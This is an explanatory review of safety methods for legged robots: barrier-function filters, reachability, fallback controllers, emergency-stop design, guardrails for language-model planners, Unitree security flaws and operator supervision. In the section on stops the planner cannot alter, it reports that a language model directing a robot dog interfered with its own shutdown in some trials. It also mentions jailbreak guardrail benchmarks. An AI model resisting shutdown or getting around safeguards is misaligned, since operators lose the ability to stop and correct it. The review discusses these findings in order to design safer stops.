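As long as h is at least zero, the robot can still stop in time. A function like h is called a control barrier function, and the states where h is at least zero form the safe set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a system that starts inside such a set never leaves it.

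The filter enforces this by limiting how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. If α is 1 per second and the robot has 1 metre to spare, h may shrink at up to 1 metre per second. With 10 cm to spare, h may shrink at no more than 10 cm per second, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all.

To apply the rule, the filter has to turn it into a limit on the robot's acceleration, u. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Rearranging gives

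u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Now suppose the camera detects the edge late, when the robot is 1.0 m away and walking at 1.5 m/s. The braking limit is 2 m/s² and α is 1 per second. The stopping distance is 0.56 m, which leaves h at 0.44 m. The formula then gives u ≤ −1.42, so the robot must brake at 1.42 m/s² or more. The filter leaves the navigation software's command unchanged if it already brakes harder than this, and replaces a command to keep walking steadily with the required braking. With many joints and several limits, the filter solves a quadratic program, a fast optimisation that finds the permitted command closest to the requested one.

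If the navigation software keeps commanding the robot forward, the robot approaches the edge more and more slowly but never reaches it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how filters of this kind can also create resting points that nobody intended. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar and stay there. It has broken no safety rule, but it is stuck where nobody can fetch it.

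### The same edge on a wet floor

If the floor is wet and the robot can actually brake at only 1 m/s², its stopping distance doubles from 0.56 to 1.13 m. The edge is 1.0 m away, so the robot goes over it at 0.5 m/s after braking as hard as it can for one second.

The filter calculated correctly throughout, but somebody had entered the wrong value of a beforehand. With the true value, h would have been −0.13 m, meaning that no command could have saved the robot by the time it detected the edge. A guarantee holds only when its model's assumptions are true, and this one depended on the robot being able to brake at 2 m/s².

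Earlier detection would have hidden the mistake. If the robot had detected the edge from more than 2.1 m away, it would have started slowing at about 2.1 m, and the filter would never have required more than about 0.85 m/s² of braking, which is achievable even on the wet floor. A long record of safe stops may therefore show only that the robot has always detected the edge early enough.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a similar test on a real robot, a Unitree Go2, which walked a three-metre course over a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. With a barrier filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the permitted area, as it did with no filter. A filter that allowed for random disturbances succeeded in four-fifths of its runs, which is still a poor success rate for a robot working at the edge of a platform.

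If engineers can put a limit on the disturbance, they can still prove a weaker guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set. In practice, engineers can set the robot's boundary some distance short of the real edge, but they still need to know how slippery the floor can get to choose that distance.

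Timing weakens the guarantee further. The theory assumes continuous correction, but a real filter holds each command until it computes the next one. In *Can I join you?* (2026), a study of humanoids moving as a group, the filter also treats a robot steered by a person as stationary between updates. The paper therefore describes its filter as a safety intervention rather than a guarantee against collisions, a description that would also fit many of the filters now running on real robots.

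### Working backwards from failure

The edge example was easy because stopping distance has a simple formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set when no such formula exists. It starts with the states that count as failure, such as every position beyond the edge. It then adds the states from which failure will follow a moment later whatever the controller does, then the states that lead unavoidably to those, and so on until the set stops growing. The states outside that set are safe.

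The result is a value V for each state, equal to the smallest safety margin the robot will have from that state onwards if the controller makes the best possible choices and the disturbances are as bad as possible. On the loading platform with known brakes, V is d − v²/(2a), the same as h before. If the braking limit could be anything from 1 to 2 m/s², V is −0.13 m for the robot in the example. The method would therefore have detected the danger, provided somebody had included wet floors among the possible disturbances.

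Reachability analysis needs equations of motion, limits on the disturbances and a lot of computation. The standard approach calculates V on a grid. With 50 values for each quantity, the edge example needs 2,500 grid points because it has only two quantities, distance and speed. A system with six quantities needs nearly 16 billion. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a Go2 with 36 quantities, which would need about 10⁶¹ points. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the exact calculation intractable for a humanoid.

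One way around the problem is to use a simpler model of the robot. The barrier-function and reachability methods used for comparison in *Shield-Loco* (2026) treat the Go2 as a unicycle, a point that rolls forward and turns. A proof based on this model can show that the robot will stay away from a wall, but it can't rule out a slipping foot because the model doesn't include feet.

Another way is to train a neural network to approximate V. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a learned barrier on a real robot among pedestrians. As in the edge example, the filter could affect the robot's speed only by limiting its acceleration. But a network can be wrong about states that weren't in its training data. Unless someone separately verifies its output, the evidence for safety comes from tests rather than proof.

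Wrong assumptions about how other objects move cause the same problem as a wet floor. In the hardware tests of *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Go2 robot had to avoid a small drone, which the training model assumed would hold its heading and speed. In one comparison, the drone turned into the robot's path. The robot hit the drone when using a Hamilton-Jacobi filter but avoided it when using the study's proposed filter.

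Engineers must also choose the right property to prove. *Winning a Won Game* compared three filters on a Go2 robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap, with 1,000 simulated episodes for each. The robot rarely completed the jump with a filter that only prevented failure. A second filter also required it to reach the far side. This often got the robot across, but it could still fall on landing because the filter's requirements ended once it reached the far side. The third filter also required the robot to stay safe after landing. Its success rate was significantly higher, and the behaviour carried over to the real robot.

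Predicting further ahead also takes more time. The filter in *Shield-Loco* simulates the robot's next five footsteps on a desktop graphics card and updates its plan three times a second. An object approaching at 1.5 m/s moves half a metre between updates. In *Layered Safety* (2026), experimenters rolled dodgeballs towards a Go2 at up to 1.5 m/s. A predictive filter alone failed because it ran too slowly, while a fast filter alone was robust but made the robot move less efficiently. Combining the two gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

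### A trusted controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, engineers pair a complex, unproved controller with a simple backup controller that they can vouch for, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the robot gets close to danger. On the loading platform, the backup could be full braking. The monitor would calculate the stopping distance for the worst floor expected and switch while the robot still had that much room. At 1.5 m/s on a floor that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, it would have to switch at least 1.13 m from the edge.

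This approach is attractive because engineers only have to prove properties of the backup controller and the monitor. But the backup must work from every state in which the monitor might activate it, and each false alarm interrupts the mission. The approach also assumes that a simple backup exists. A wheeled cart can simply brake, but a walking robot must actively balance even to stop, so its backup may be about as complicated as the controller it replaces.

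Sun and colleagues tried this on a Unitree G1, a humanoid that had to take an object from a conveyor and carry it elsewhere. Their backup is a learned controller that brings the robot to a stable stance. In simulation, they started the backup at thousands of points in the task, recorded whether the robot reached the stance without falling or hitting anything, and trained a network to predict the outcome.

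The network's usefulness depends on where engineers set its alarm threshold. At the strictest of six settings, it recognised 99.4% of the states from which a stop would fail, but raised false alarms in 38% of the states from which a stop would succeed. At the loosest, false alarms fell to about 1%, but it missed 18% of the dangerous states. On five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94% of the dangerous states and raised false alarms in 30% of the others. In a separate simulation with more floor friction than usual, the share of dangerous states it recognised fell from 89% to 75%. The backup brakes hard, which can tip the robot over its own feet when the floor has more grip than expected.

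Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% satisfies SIL 2, an industrial rating for the reliability of safety functions. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) disagree about the same monitor in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, although three people worked on both papers. They write that a monitor learned from data does not by itself supply an argument for certification. Their view is more convincing because the 99% figure comes from simulation, at a setting that would interrupt more than a third of the safe moments, and because a SIL 2 rating also has to cover faults in the hardware and software that run the monitor.

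### Putting uncertainty into the filter

The April 2026 preprint *SafeMind* tries to deal with the wet floor inside the filter itself. In simplified form, it changes the barrier rule to

expected dh/dt ≥ −αh + κσ

Here σ measures how uncertain the change in h is, and κ sets how much weight the filter gives to that uncertainty. With σ at 0.1 m/s and κ at 3 on the loading platform, the required braking rises from 1.42 to 1.82 m/s², and a robot that detects the edge from far away starts slowing about 30 cm sooner. The earlier start can help even on a floor that can supply only 1 m/s², where the extra braking is unavailable.

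SafeMind estimates the uncertainty in two parts. Several learned models predict the robot's motion, and disagreement between them is a sign of unfamiliar conditions. A separate network predicts ordinary noise from the sensors and the ground. The software also adjusts κ as the robot walks. When the robot stepped from a flat floor onto a slippery one, κ rose to an average peak of 4.8, then fell more slowly than it had risen. Another network turns instructions such as "avoid wet surfaces" into distances and margins, but physical limits such as balance take priority. The whole calculation takes about 2.1 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, well within the 5 milliseconds available at 200 Hz.

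Across 2,400 simulated episodes on 12 kinds of terrain, the robot was outside its safety limits in 0.58% of time steps. The rate was 1.96% for BarrierNet, a barrier method that doesn't account for uncertainty, and 7.84% for plain model predictive control. In 20 trials on a real polished epoxy floor, the robot's rate was 0.88%, compared with 5.3% for BarrierNet. Most of the benefit seems to come from the added caution, because removing it (κ = 0) raised the simulated rate to 5.92%.

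These are good results, but 0.58% of time steps is about 21 seconds in every hour of walking. Many violations will have been minor, such as a foot passing too close to the ground. The rate also climbs as the simulated world departs further from the model:

| Added uncertainty | SafeMind | Robust MPC | BarrierNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
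| 35% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 9.7% |

*SafeMind* describes the growth in its rate as markedly sublinear, but the table contradicts this. The rate rises by 0.6 percentage points over the first 15% of added uncertainty and by 1.4 points over the last 10%. SafeMind has the lowest rate in every row, but it offers no protection against conditions that keep getting worse.

The method's "formal safety guarantees" are proved only under two conditions. First, the filter must be able to find a permitted command in every safe state. When no such command exists, the software relaxes the rule, as it would for the robot on the wet platform. Second, the proof holds only between changes in foot contact, which occur several times a second when a robot trots. At those changes, the robot depends on extra margins and its ordinary balance control.

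### When stopping is the hazard

On most industrial machines, the emergency stop cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor then comes to rest and stays there without energy or software. The parts that cut the power are very reliable. Ding and colleagues cite a reference design in which two monitored switches disconnect the motors, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours.

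A dynamically balancing robot that loses power falls, perhaps onto a person, down a staircase or into the hazard it was inspecting. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, lists this among the risks that new standards such as ISO 25785-1 address. Ding and colleagues call the problem the fail-passive gap, because a balancing robot's safe state is standing still, which requires a working controller and a charged battery.

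They located the gap by building a conventional safety system around a G1 in a small factory cell. A light curtain, which nobody could install in a collapsed building, detected anyone entering, and a safety-rated computer sent a stop signal by radio. Established methods can rate everything up to the moment the signal leaves that computer, but not the robot's response, which takes up to a second of a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. In 1.1 seconds, a person walking at the 1.6 m/s that the relevant standard assumes covers 1.76 m, so the curtain must stand at least that far from the robot.

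Stopping a balancing robot too abruptly can knock it over. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that during a fast run or an aerial phase, a controlled fall can be better than forcing an upright stop. Its learned stopping method succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting states and failed from about 6,500.

Most of this evidence comes from humanoids, but a quadruped has a passive safe state if it can get down safely, because it can lie on the ground without power. Not every resting position is suitable, though. *Ascento* (2020) describes a two-wheeled balancing robot that enters some resting positions under control by applying a small torque to its wheels. It cannot enter the position on its side that way, and cannot get up from it.

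### Choosing how to stop

A quadruped can respond to a fault or a stop command in four main ways. One is freezing, which for a trotting robot means finishing the current step and then standing still.

| Response | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | A switch | The robot collapses where it is |
| Sit, then cut the power | Balance until the body is down, and clear, fairly level ground | The body comes down on whatever is underneath |
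| Freeze and stay standing | Balance and battery for as long as the stop lasts | A later fault or a flat battery causes a fall |
| Retreat | Balance, navigation and a passable route | The robot moves unsupervised where people may have entered |

Machinery standards require an emergency stop to remove power, either immediately or after a controlled stop. A robot that sits down before cutting its power can meet this requirement, but one that has to keep balancing can't, because it would need power indefinitely.

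A robot beside a casualty should usually freeze first. Cutting its power could drop a 50 kg machine such as ANYmal onto the person, and making it sit could trap a limb. If it retreats, it has to step next to someone whom the walking policy may treat as part of the terrain. Any arm on the robot should freeze too, because failed stops in the G1 experiment typically happened when the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. The exception is a robot that is already pressing on the person, since freezing maintains the pressure. A rescuer at the scene therefore needs a power switch as well as a freeze command, and should support the robot's weight before cutting the power.

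A sealed reactor hall has no people in it, so a collapse threatens only the robot and the equipment. The larger risk is that the robot gets stranded where it blocks the route for the next one. Radiation also damages electronics over time, so waiting adds to the damage. Retreat is usually best while the robot can still walk and find its way back. If it can't, it should sit somewhere out of the way. An immediate power cut makes sense mainly when the robot is pushing or pulling on something it could break, such as a valve.

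When a robot loses radio contact, the right response depends on how long it has been out of contact and where it is. Many dropouts are short, so the robot can begin by standing still. If the link doesn't return, it can walk back to where it last had a signal, and sit if the route is blocked or the battery runs low. On a staircase it should continue to the nearest landing first, because neither sitting nor a power cut is safe on the steps. An automatic power cut after a late check-in, as on Spot, can do the most harm on stairs.

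The best test evidence covers only the first of those steps. Ding and colleagues broke the G1's link in four ways, such as switching off the access point, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The tests also took place on the floor of a factory cell, so they don't show whether the robot would stop safely on rubble.

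Retreat can also cause harm, depending on the mission. It could take away a trapped person's only voice link, or send the robot into rescuers who have followed it in. Once the robot loses its link to the operators, they can't tell it which of these risks matters more, so a person has to choose a lost-link response for each part of the route beforehand.

### Why proofs lag behind what robots can do

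A filter can only protect a robot from an edge if the filter has a value for d. Frey and colleagues single out the difficulty of defining safe states when the robot can observe only part of its situation. The hardware demonstrations often avoid this difficulty. Both the Go2 on the slippery ramp and the one avoiding the drone got their positions from an external tracking system, and the G1 at the conveyor located itself with a three-camera system. A collapsed building has no such system. The learned fallback to blind walking can keep a robot upright when its camera fails, but it can't provide the distance to an edge that the robot no longer sees.

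Contact with the ground is hard to put into equations. Each of a quadruped's four feet is either on the ground or off it, which gives 16 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. The robot switches between combinations with small impacts, and the forces depend on the ground's friction and softness, which it learns about only by stepping. On a ship, the deck also moves, and Chang and colleagues note that this movement is often only partly observable and hard to predict. Because the robot's own steps can move the deck of a small boat, as they also note, a proof for a robot there would have to model the boat as well.

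Some harms are also hard to define as a set of states. The filter in *Winning a Won Game* combines body clearance, tilt and contact force, which software can calculate. A minimum distance from people is also easy to specify. In *SafeMind*'s trials, the robot never came closer than the instructed 1.5 m to a moving operator, while the BarrierNet version came closer six times. But the filter can only act on people whom the robot's sensors have located. It is far harder to write a function that becomes negative just before a footstep shifts a slab onto someone buried underneath.

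## Robots directed by language models, and the security of the command link

Engineers increasingly place a language model above a robot's navigation and walking software because it lets an operator give orders in ordinary words. It can also process descriptions of hazards that are very hard to write as a function, such as a slab that might shift onto someone buried under it. But a language model can misinterpret an order, and the navigation and walking software will then competently carry out the wrong action.

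### From a sentence to a series of commands

A language-model planner turns spoken or written instructions into a sequence of robot commands. Engineers give the model a list of commands the robot can carry out, such as "go to a place" or "grab an object". The model receives the operator's instruction, usually with a camera image or a description of the scene, and chooses commands from the list. The robot's ordinary navigation and walking software then carries out each command.

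The list of commands is itself a safeguard, because a robot with no command for turning handles can't turn one, however badly the planner misinterprets an order. But the list doesn't restrict where or when the robot uses each command, and even "go to a place" can cause harm if the place is wrong.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes newer robots that use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into control commands. These models produce no explicit plan, so a person or program has nothing to check before the robot moves. The main protection is therefore to limit the movements themselves.

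### "Check the valve and come back"

Suppose a four-legged robot with an arm is inspecting a chemical plant. It accepts commands to go to a place, photograph an object, turn a handle and return to base. The operator types "check the valve and come back", meaning that the robot should photograph the valve's position indicator and return the way it came. The order doesn't mention the photograph or the route, so the planner has to fill in both.

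| Words | Possible misreading | Hazard | What the lower layers detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "check" | Turn the handle to test it | Steam or gas escapes | Normal force on the arm, steady balance |
| "the valve" | Photograph the valve next to it | The operator opens a line on the strength of a false report | A completed route |
| "come back" | Take the shortest way, through a contaminated room | The robot carries contamination out | A flat, clear floor |

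Turning the handle is a reasonable guess, since technicians do test valves that way. The arm pushes against the handle, the walking policy detects the reaction force, and the legs brace against it. A safety filter like those that keep robots away from edges would not intervene, because the robot is far from any edge and the force is within its limits. Better walking software makes the robot more likely to complete the wrong action.

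### Rules about distance and rules about meaning

A computer can check the rule "stay 1.5 metres from people" mechanically, as a safety filter checks the distance to an edge. The sensor readings may be wrong, but the calculation is always the same and takes almost no time.

No such calculation exists for the rule "Do not operate a valve that is in use", and no sensor on the robot measures "in use". Whether a valve is in use may depend on a label, a work permit, or what the operator meant by "check", and two experienced engineers might disagree. Somebody or something has to interpret the rule before a computer can apply it. Kim and colleagues point out that a physical safety filter can't work out that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context, while systems that reason about meaning can't act fast enough to prevent a collision.

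People can do some of the interpretation in advance. If an engineer specifies before the mission that the arm may touch only valves 12 and 14, the software can compare each target with that list. This check requires no judgment, but it protects only against mistakes the engineer anticipated, and the robot still has to identify the valves correctly.

### Guardrails outside the planner

Kim and colleagues argue that these robots need guardrail modules outside the language model that can block or change its output. They distinguish action safety, which concerns physical limits such as avoiding collisions, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. They also include human-centred safety, which means that people find the robot predictable and can judge how far to trust it.

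The design has two gates, and every command must pass through them to reach the motors. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it, request a new one or ask the user a question. An action gate then adjusts any motor command that would break a physical limit, whatever plan the command came from. In the chemical plant, the decision gate should catch the plan to turn the handle, and the action gate should keep the arm from hitting a pipe.

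The case for this design is that each method is inadequate on its own. Training the language model to behave safely improves its typical behaviour, but nothing blocks an unsafe action when the training fails. A physical filter alone doesn't account for the meaning of an action, and a plan checker alone can't keep a robot from slipping or colliding. These criticisms are persuasive, but the paper contains no experiments, so it does not show that the combination catches enough unsafe actions.

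Kim and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. A decision gate that can judge meaning will probably contain a language model too. If that model learned from much of the same data as the planner, both may make the same mistake about the valve.

Guardrails can also cause harm by stopping the robot at a bad moment. In one of the paper's examples, a child walks towards a household robot that is carrying a hot pan. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. The proposed alternative is to increase the robot's minimum distance from the child from 0.3 to 1.0 metres and let it put the pan down somewhere further away. A judgement about the meaning of the situation sets this distance, and the action gate enforces it mechanically.

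### Testing a guardrail

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built SafeGate, a guardrail that checks commands before a robot carries them out. A language model, GPT-4o, must list a command's possible hazards, considering the task, the surroundings and the person the robot serves, as well as any missing information. Software matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, and fixed rules then produce a decision. SafeGate rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers to a person when critical information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise allows the command.

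Each approved command comes with a contract that lists conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that trigger a halt. For the valve, the contract might require the number on the tag to match the number in the order before the arm moves. Software checks the whole plan against the contract before the robot starts, and a monitor repeats the checks while the robot works. These checks are mechanical, but the contract omits any hazard that the language model overlooked at the beginning.

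The main test used 230 invented commands for assisting people, handling objects and navigating. Of these, 83 were safe, 100 were unsafe, and most of the rest were ambiguous, so the right response was to ask for more information. SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier guardrails, can only accept or refuse a command. The researchers also gave two general language models the same information in a single prompt.

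| Method | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate blocked 6 of the 83 safe commands, while GPT-4o alone blocked 40, including routine ones. SafeGate also runs on GPT-4o, so the improvement comes from the structure around the model, which is encouraging because engineers can inspect that structure.

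The zero in SafeGate's row should be read with more caution. With no failures in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The researchers also wrote the first set of templates and supplied the benchmark, so the test hazards probably resemble the templates more closely than hazards in the field would.

SafeGate compares least well in the last column, where it deferred on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues explain that SafeGate authorises ambiguous commands that it can resolve by reasoning, though they also say that its deferral needs further work. "Check the valve" is an ambiguous command, so this column matters to an inspection team at least as much as the others.

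In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios, while RoboGuard let 28 of them through. The simulator test included no safe scenarios, so a guardrail that refused everything would have scored just as well as SafeGate. The tests on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

SafeGate's templates were written for homes and wouldn't cover many of the hazards in a reactor hall. For those hazards, SafeGate would wait for a person to write a new template, which could strand the robot if the radio link had failed.

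### What false alarms cost

Operators may also be tempted to switch off a guardrail that often blocks safe commands. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how several guardrails affected an agent's performance on safe tasks. The agent completed 61.9% of the tasks without a guardrail and 59.2% with Llama Guard, a language model trained to flag unsafe text, checking at the perception stage. The false-alarm rate at that stage was 2.7%.

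When Llama Guard checked the written plan instead, the rate rose to 18.4%, probably because a detailed plan contains action verbs that can look dangerous out of context, as in "turn the handle". The higher rate is a problem for a decision gate, which has to judge the plan.

Giving the guardrails the robot's camera image reduced false alarms. For EMBGuard, another guardrail, the false alarm rate when checking plans fell from 26.8% to 18.1%, and the agent completed more tasks. But the image also made the signs of danger less prominent, so more attacks got through.

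Speed was a further problem. RoboSafe, the slowest guardrail, had a latency ratio of about 20. If a planner that normally decides once a second took 20 times as long, a quadruped walking at 0.5 metres per second would cover 10 metres between decisions. The robot would have to stand still while it waited for each decision, or rely on faster software to keep it safe.

### A stop that the planner cannot alter

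Kim and colleagues note that researchers have bypassed the safeguards of language-model robots in tests. Operators therefore still need a way to stop the robot when its safeguards fail. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model directing a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Such results may reflect unclear instructions rather than self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier software-only test by Palisade Research and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to finish what it had identified as its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a single study of a single task can't support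 broad conclusions. He also notes that in a software study of thirteen models by Palisade's researchers, the problem lay largely with one, Grok 4.

This reply only partly explains the robot results. According to Palisade Research, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the interference less common on the robot but did not eliminate it in simulation. Google DeepMind did not test the robot, so the cause of the interference on the robot remains unresolved.

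Engineers can design the stop without first settling the cause. Unclear instructions are normal in the field, and an operator may type "check the valve and come back" without mentioning shutdown. A robot near people needs a stop that works even when the prompt is badly written, so the stop must not run through any software that the planner can alter.

The operator's stop command should go directly to the walking controller or the motor power, without interpretation by the language model. The planner should have no permission to change, delay or cancel the stop, and should preferably run on a different computer from the one that handles it. Spot's emergency-stop service, which relies on regular check-ins from a computer, can provide this separation. Running the check-in program on the planner's own computer reduces that separation.

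After its monitor halts the robot, SafeGate rejects every further action, so the planner can't override the halt with a new plan. This protection also depends on the planner having no access to the monitor's code. The halt must leave the balance controller running long enough for the robot to reach a safe state suited to its location.

### Who else can give the robot orders

Separating the stop function from the planner gives little protection if an attacker can take over the whole robot. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw of this kind in Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of a robot, which could then take over other Unitree robots nearby without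 further help. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said they ignored his attempts to warn them.

Bluetooth has a short range, so the danger depends on how close an attacker can get to the robot. An outsider would struggle to get near a robot in a sealed reactor hall, but at an armed standoff the robot may work within a few metres of the person with the strongest reason to attack it.

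Unitree was slow to respond after the researchers first contacted it in May 2025. According to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory by the security group AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying later that month. On 29 September, nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

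The 2025 flaw still appears to have no publicly confirmed fix. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-39519*, an undated entry in a security database, lists no corrected version and suggests switching Bluetooth off. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that an independent tester had found a takeover flaw in a Unitree robot dog, as well as a known flaw about a year old.

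Updates may not be a fully reliable remedy either. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes a weakness in the protection of update files, which appeared to affect all Unitree products in February 2026. According to the advisory, nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

Unitree has handled a more recent case better. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws that let attackers take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) noted that nobody had yet publicly verified a corrected version. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree had already closed a related gap in its cloud service in July, and on 1 September it released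 software that reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme praised the company's quick response but had not checked the fix.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, which armed forces use, has similar problems to Unitree's robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an INCIBE advisory warning that someone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger its emergency stop, and that another flaw could let an attacker lock out the real operator. The advisory lists no fix. In a new public database of robot flaws, about half of the entries specific to robots (127 of 255) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

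An attacker who can trigger the emergency stop can make a balancing robot fall on a staircase or strand it in a corridor, so the robot must verify that a stop command sent by radio comes from an authorised person. A rescuer can't be expected to have a password, so the power switch on the robot must work for anyone. This switch should cut the motor power through its own circuit, because an attacker who controls the robot's main computer also controls any guardrails that run on it.

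## Experiments on the people who supervise robots

A stop command protects people only if someone gives it in time. Safety plans for robots usually leave this to a supervisor, who watches the robot and intervenes when something goes wrong. Most research on whether people can do this job comes from industrial plants, aircraft, rescue drills and simulators.

### A reliable robot and an unpractised operator

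The basic problem of supervising robots is older than mobile robots. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mainly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both tasks get harder as the machine improves.

Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. The takeover also comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the system. In the plants that Bainbridge describes, operators who controlled the process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift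 to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over a robot that is halfway down a staircase has no such preparation.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. If a robot falls once in 200 hours, as Boston Dynamics roughly claims for Spot, its operator will supervise about 130 missions of 90 minutes between falls. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

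Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Bainbridge gave this warning about industrial processes, but it applies well to adaptive robots. A policy that changes a robot's gait within half a second of a leg being damaged keeps the robot walking, and the damage may be hard to see on video from the robot's own camera. The small quadruped that lost its hip on the test stairs had reached the bottom in every trial. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail in obvious ways and that they monitor themselves for unusual changes.

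*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's experiments, so it can't be used to predict how much worse a particular operator will perform. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology and found that the ironies remained.

### Four steps to a rescue

To rescue a robot, an operator has to notice the trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act. In the earlier example, a quadruped moving at 0.5 metres per second loses its camera view to dust two metres before a trench, so it reaches the edge in four seconds. The times below are assumptions for an attentive operator with a good radio link.

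| Step | What has to happen | Time | Distance walked by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture arrives | The link delivers the video | 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Notice | The operator sees that the picture has gone grey | 1.5 s | 0.90 m |
| Understand | The operator realises that the robot can't see either, and remembers the trench | 2.0 s | 1.90 m |
| Decide | The operator chooses to stop rather than steer | 0.7 s | 2.25 m |
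| Act | The operator presses the button | 0.4 s | 2.45 m |
| Command arrives | The link delivers the stop | 0.3 s | 2.60 m |

The robot walks into the trench while the operator is still deciding. A perfect radio link and an instant button would save only one of the 5.2 seconds, which is not enough. A message reading "camera blocked, trench ahead" could save more, because the operator would notice and understand the problem sooner.

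In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study of simulated search robots, Olsen and Wood break down the operator's time in a similar way. The operator reviews all the robots and picks one, recalls what it was doing, solves its problem and gives the command. In their experience, giving the command takes a small part of the total time when one person handles several robots.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, say that an operator can take anywhere from seconds to minutes to notice that a vehicle needs help. They attribute these delays to boredom and complacency as well as overload, so giving the operator less to do won't necessarily help.

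Bainbridge divides the work between people and automation by how much time there is to respond. A person can handle a shutdown if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. By this rule, the robot's software should handle stopping before the trench, while a person can reasonably make decisions that the robot can stand and wait for.

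### Seeing a site through a robot's camera

Understanding is the slowest step in the table. It depends on what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving the surroundings, grasping what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. An operator in another building has to get all of this from a camera, which is often close to the ground and pointed at broken concrete.

In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) observed five people operating remote-controlled robots during a realistic 16-hour search-and-rescue drill and analysed what they said to their teammates. The operators had difficulty building and keeping situation awareness, and asked others for help. Much of the talk was about matching the robot's view to what the team already knew of the site and where to search next.

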